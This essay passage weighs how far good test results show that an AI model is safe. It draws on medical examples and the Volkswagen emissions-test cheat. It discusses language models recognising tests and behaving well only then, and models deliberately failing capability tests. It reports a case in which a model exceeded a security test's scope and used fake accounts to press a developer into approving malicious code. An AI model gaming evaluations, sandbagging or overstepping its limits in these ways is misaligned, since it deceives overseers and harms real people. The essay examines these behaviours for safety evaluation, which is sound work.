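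Doctors also rely on treatments they can't explain, as the philosopher Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not discover how it relieves pain until 1971. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades and are still not sure why it steadies people's moods. London argues that medical theories about mechanisms are often incomplete or wrong, so doctors who insisted on an explanation could easily choose a worse treatment.

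A trial of heart drugs supports him. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with these irregularities were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in a trial whose full results were published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The doctors were wrong about whether patients should take the drugs, even though they correctly understood the effect on heartbeats.

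London thinks a good record justifies only some uses of a system. He wants regulators to limit medical AI to the tasks on which studies have shown it to be accurate.

### Conditions unlike the test

In the 1990s, Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but Caruana advised against using it because a simpler program, whose rules people could read, had learned from the same records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had done well because hospitals recognised the danger and gave them intensive care.

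The network had probably learned the same pattern. More testing on records from the same hospitals would have made it look even better, because it correctly predicted how asthmatic patients fared with intensive care. But if a hospital had used its predictions to send those patients home, they would have lost the care that made the predictions accurate.

Philosophers of medicine have long debated how much researchers need to know about mechanisms. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), Federica Russo and Jon Williamson claim that researchers normally need two kinds of evidence to establish that one thing causes another: evidence that the two are correlated in the right way, and evidence of a mechanism that could explain the correlation. This claim is now called the Russo–Williamson thesis. Evidence of a mechanism helps rule out other explanations for a correlation, such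 as age, which explains why children with longer feet read better. Evidence of a correlation is needed because a real mechanism may make no overall difference if something else in the body cancels it out.

Critics reply that doctors have often established causes without knowing the mechanism. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors in his Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Many of his colleagues were unconvinced, partly because his explanation did not fit what they believed about disease. He was right about the handwashing, and women died because other hospitals were slow to adopt it. Critics also point to cases like the heart drugs, where doctors relied on a plausible mechanism and were wrong.

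Defenders of the thesis answer that researchers need evidence that a mechanism exists, but don't need to know its details. They add that a large, well-run trial can supply this evidence, because it rules out most other explanations of the correlation. This makes the thesis much more plausible but also much less demanding. If a good trial can provide evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, someone who judges language models by their behaviour could accept an equivalent rule for them.

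Knowing about mechanisms is more useful when researchers have to apply a result somewhere new. Daniel Steel discusses an example in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Aflatoxin, a poison from a mould that grows on nuts and grain, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers couldn't ethically feed it to people to find out which animal we resemble, so they compared how the three species break it down. They found that mice are much better than rats or people at neutralising the dangerous compound this produces, which suggested that the results from rats were the better guide for people.

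This reasoning seems circular. If researchers had to understand the whole mechanism in people before they could learn anything from rats, they would no longer need to study rats. Steel answers that they only have to compare the stages where the species are likely to differ.

Similarly, someone who wants to use a model in new conditions needs to know what its good results depended on and whether that will change. Caruana could see the danger without knowing how the network made its predictions, because he knew one pattern it had probably learned and why that pattern held. People can also find out by testing a system in the new conditions if that is safe, but here a test would have risked the lives of asthmatic patients by sending them home.

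### When the system can recognise a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could detect an official emissions test, partly from the movements of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test, so the cars always passed, but made the controls much less effective on the road. Researchers from West Virginia University detected the excess emissions without examining the software. They put measuring equipment in some cars, drove them on the road, and reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

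Language models can also recognise tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaving consistently whether or not the model recognises a test. A model that recognises every test causes no difficulty if it behaves the same in all of them and outside them.

Recognising a test does not help a model get a physics problem right, so Astra's score is still good evidence of what it can do. A low score would be less trustworthy, because a model could get problems wrong on purpose. In tests of conduct, high scores are harder to trust, because they show that a model can behave well but not whether it will when it isn't being tested.

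Suppose a badly behaved model does something harmful in 5% of situations, except when it recognises a test, in which case it never does. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, and each test is independent, its chance of getting through *n* tests without doing any harm is

$$\bigl(1 - 0.05\,(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

A well-behaved model always gets through. For 100 tests, the results are:

| Share of tests the bad model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | Likelihood ratio in favour of good behaviour |
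|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | about 169 |
| 90% | 61% | about 1.7 |
| All | 100% | 1 |

More tests can help a lot if the model fails to recognise some of them. With 1,000 tests, a model that recognised 90% would have a 0.7% chance of passing them all. If the model recognises every test, running even a million would tell us no more than running one.

Frontier models recognise tests quite often. Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs of this in its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the signs of recognition seemed connected to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, recognition changed the model's behaviour. Without one, it is hard to know how far to discount the good results.

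A test result can have more than one explanation, as a security test in 2026 shows. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left its internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have had better training, or they may have realised that they were in a test. Only better training would be a reason to expect better behaviour elsewhere.

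The same uncertainty affects judgements about catastrophic risk. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the dangers its models pose, including misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October.

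Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

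One reason to share their doubt about the methods is that models may recognize when they are being tested. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic in an earlier review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If a misaligned model would have passed the same tests, Anthropic would have reached the same rating whether or not its models were misaligned.

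The argument from limited capabilities avoids part of this problem, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe won't cause one when unobserved either. But the argument still depends on tests that a model could fail deliberately, so Anthropic also has to argue that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The argument also gets weaker as models become more capable.

Developers can observe models in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars, or build tests from real work so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests. Both methods give good evidence about common situations but much weaker evidence about how a model would act if it had a rare chance to do enormous damage, because developers can't wait for several such chances to arise and observe the results. A model's written reasoning may show that it is treating a task as a possible test,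 but models increasingly solve problems without writing out any reasoning.

Researchers can also look for the internal activity that accompanies recognition of a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. The case for looking inside a model is stronger here than for any other use of a score, because a badly behaved model might show the same good behaviour in tests. But even here, researchers are trying to learn only whether recognising a test changes what the model does, and they could learn that long before they could explain how it produces its answers.
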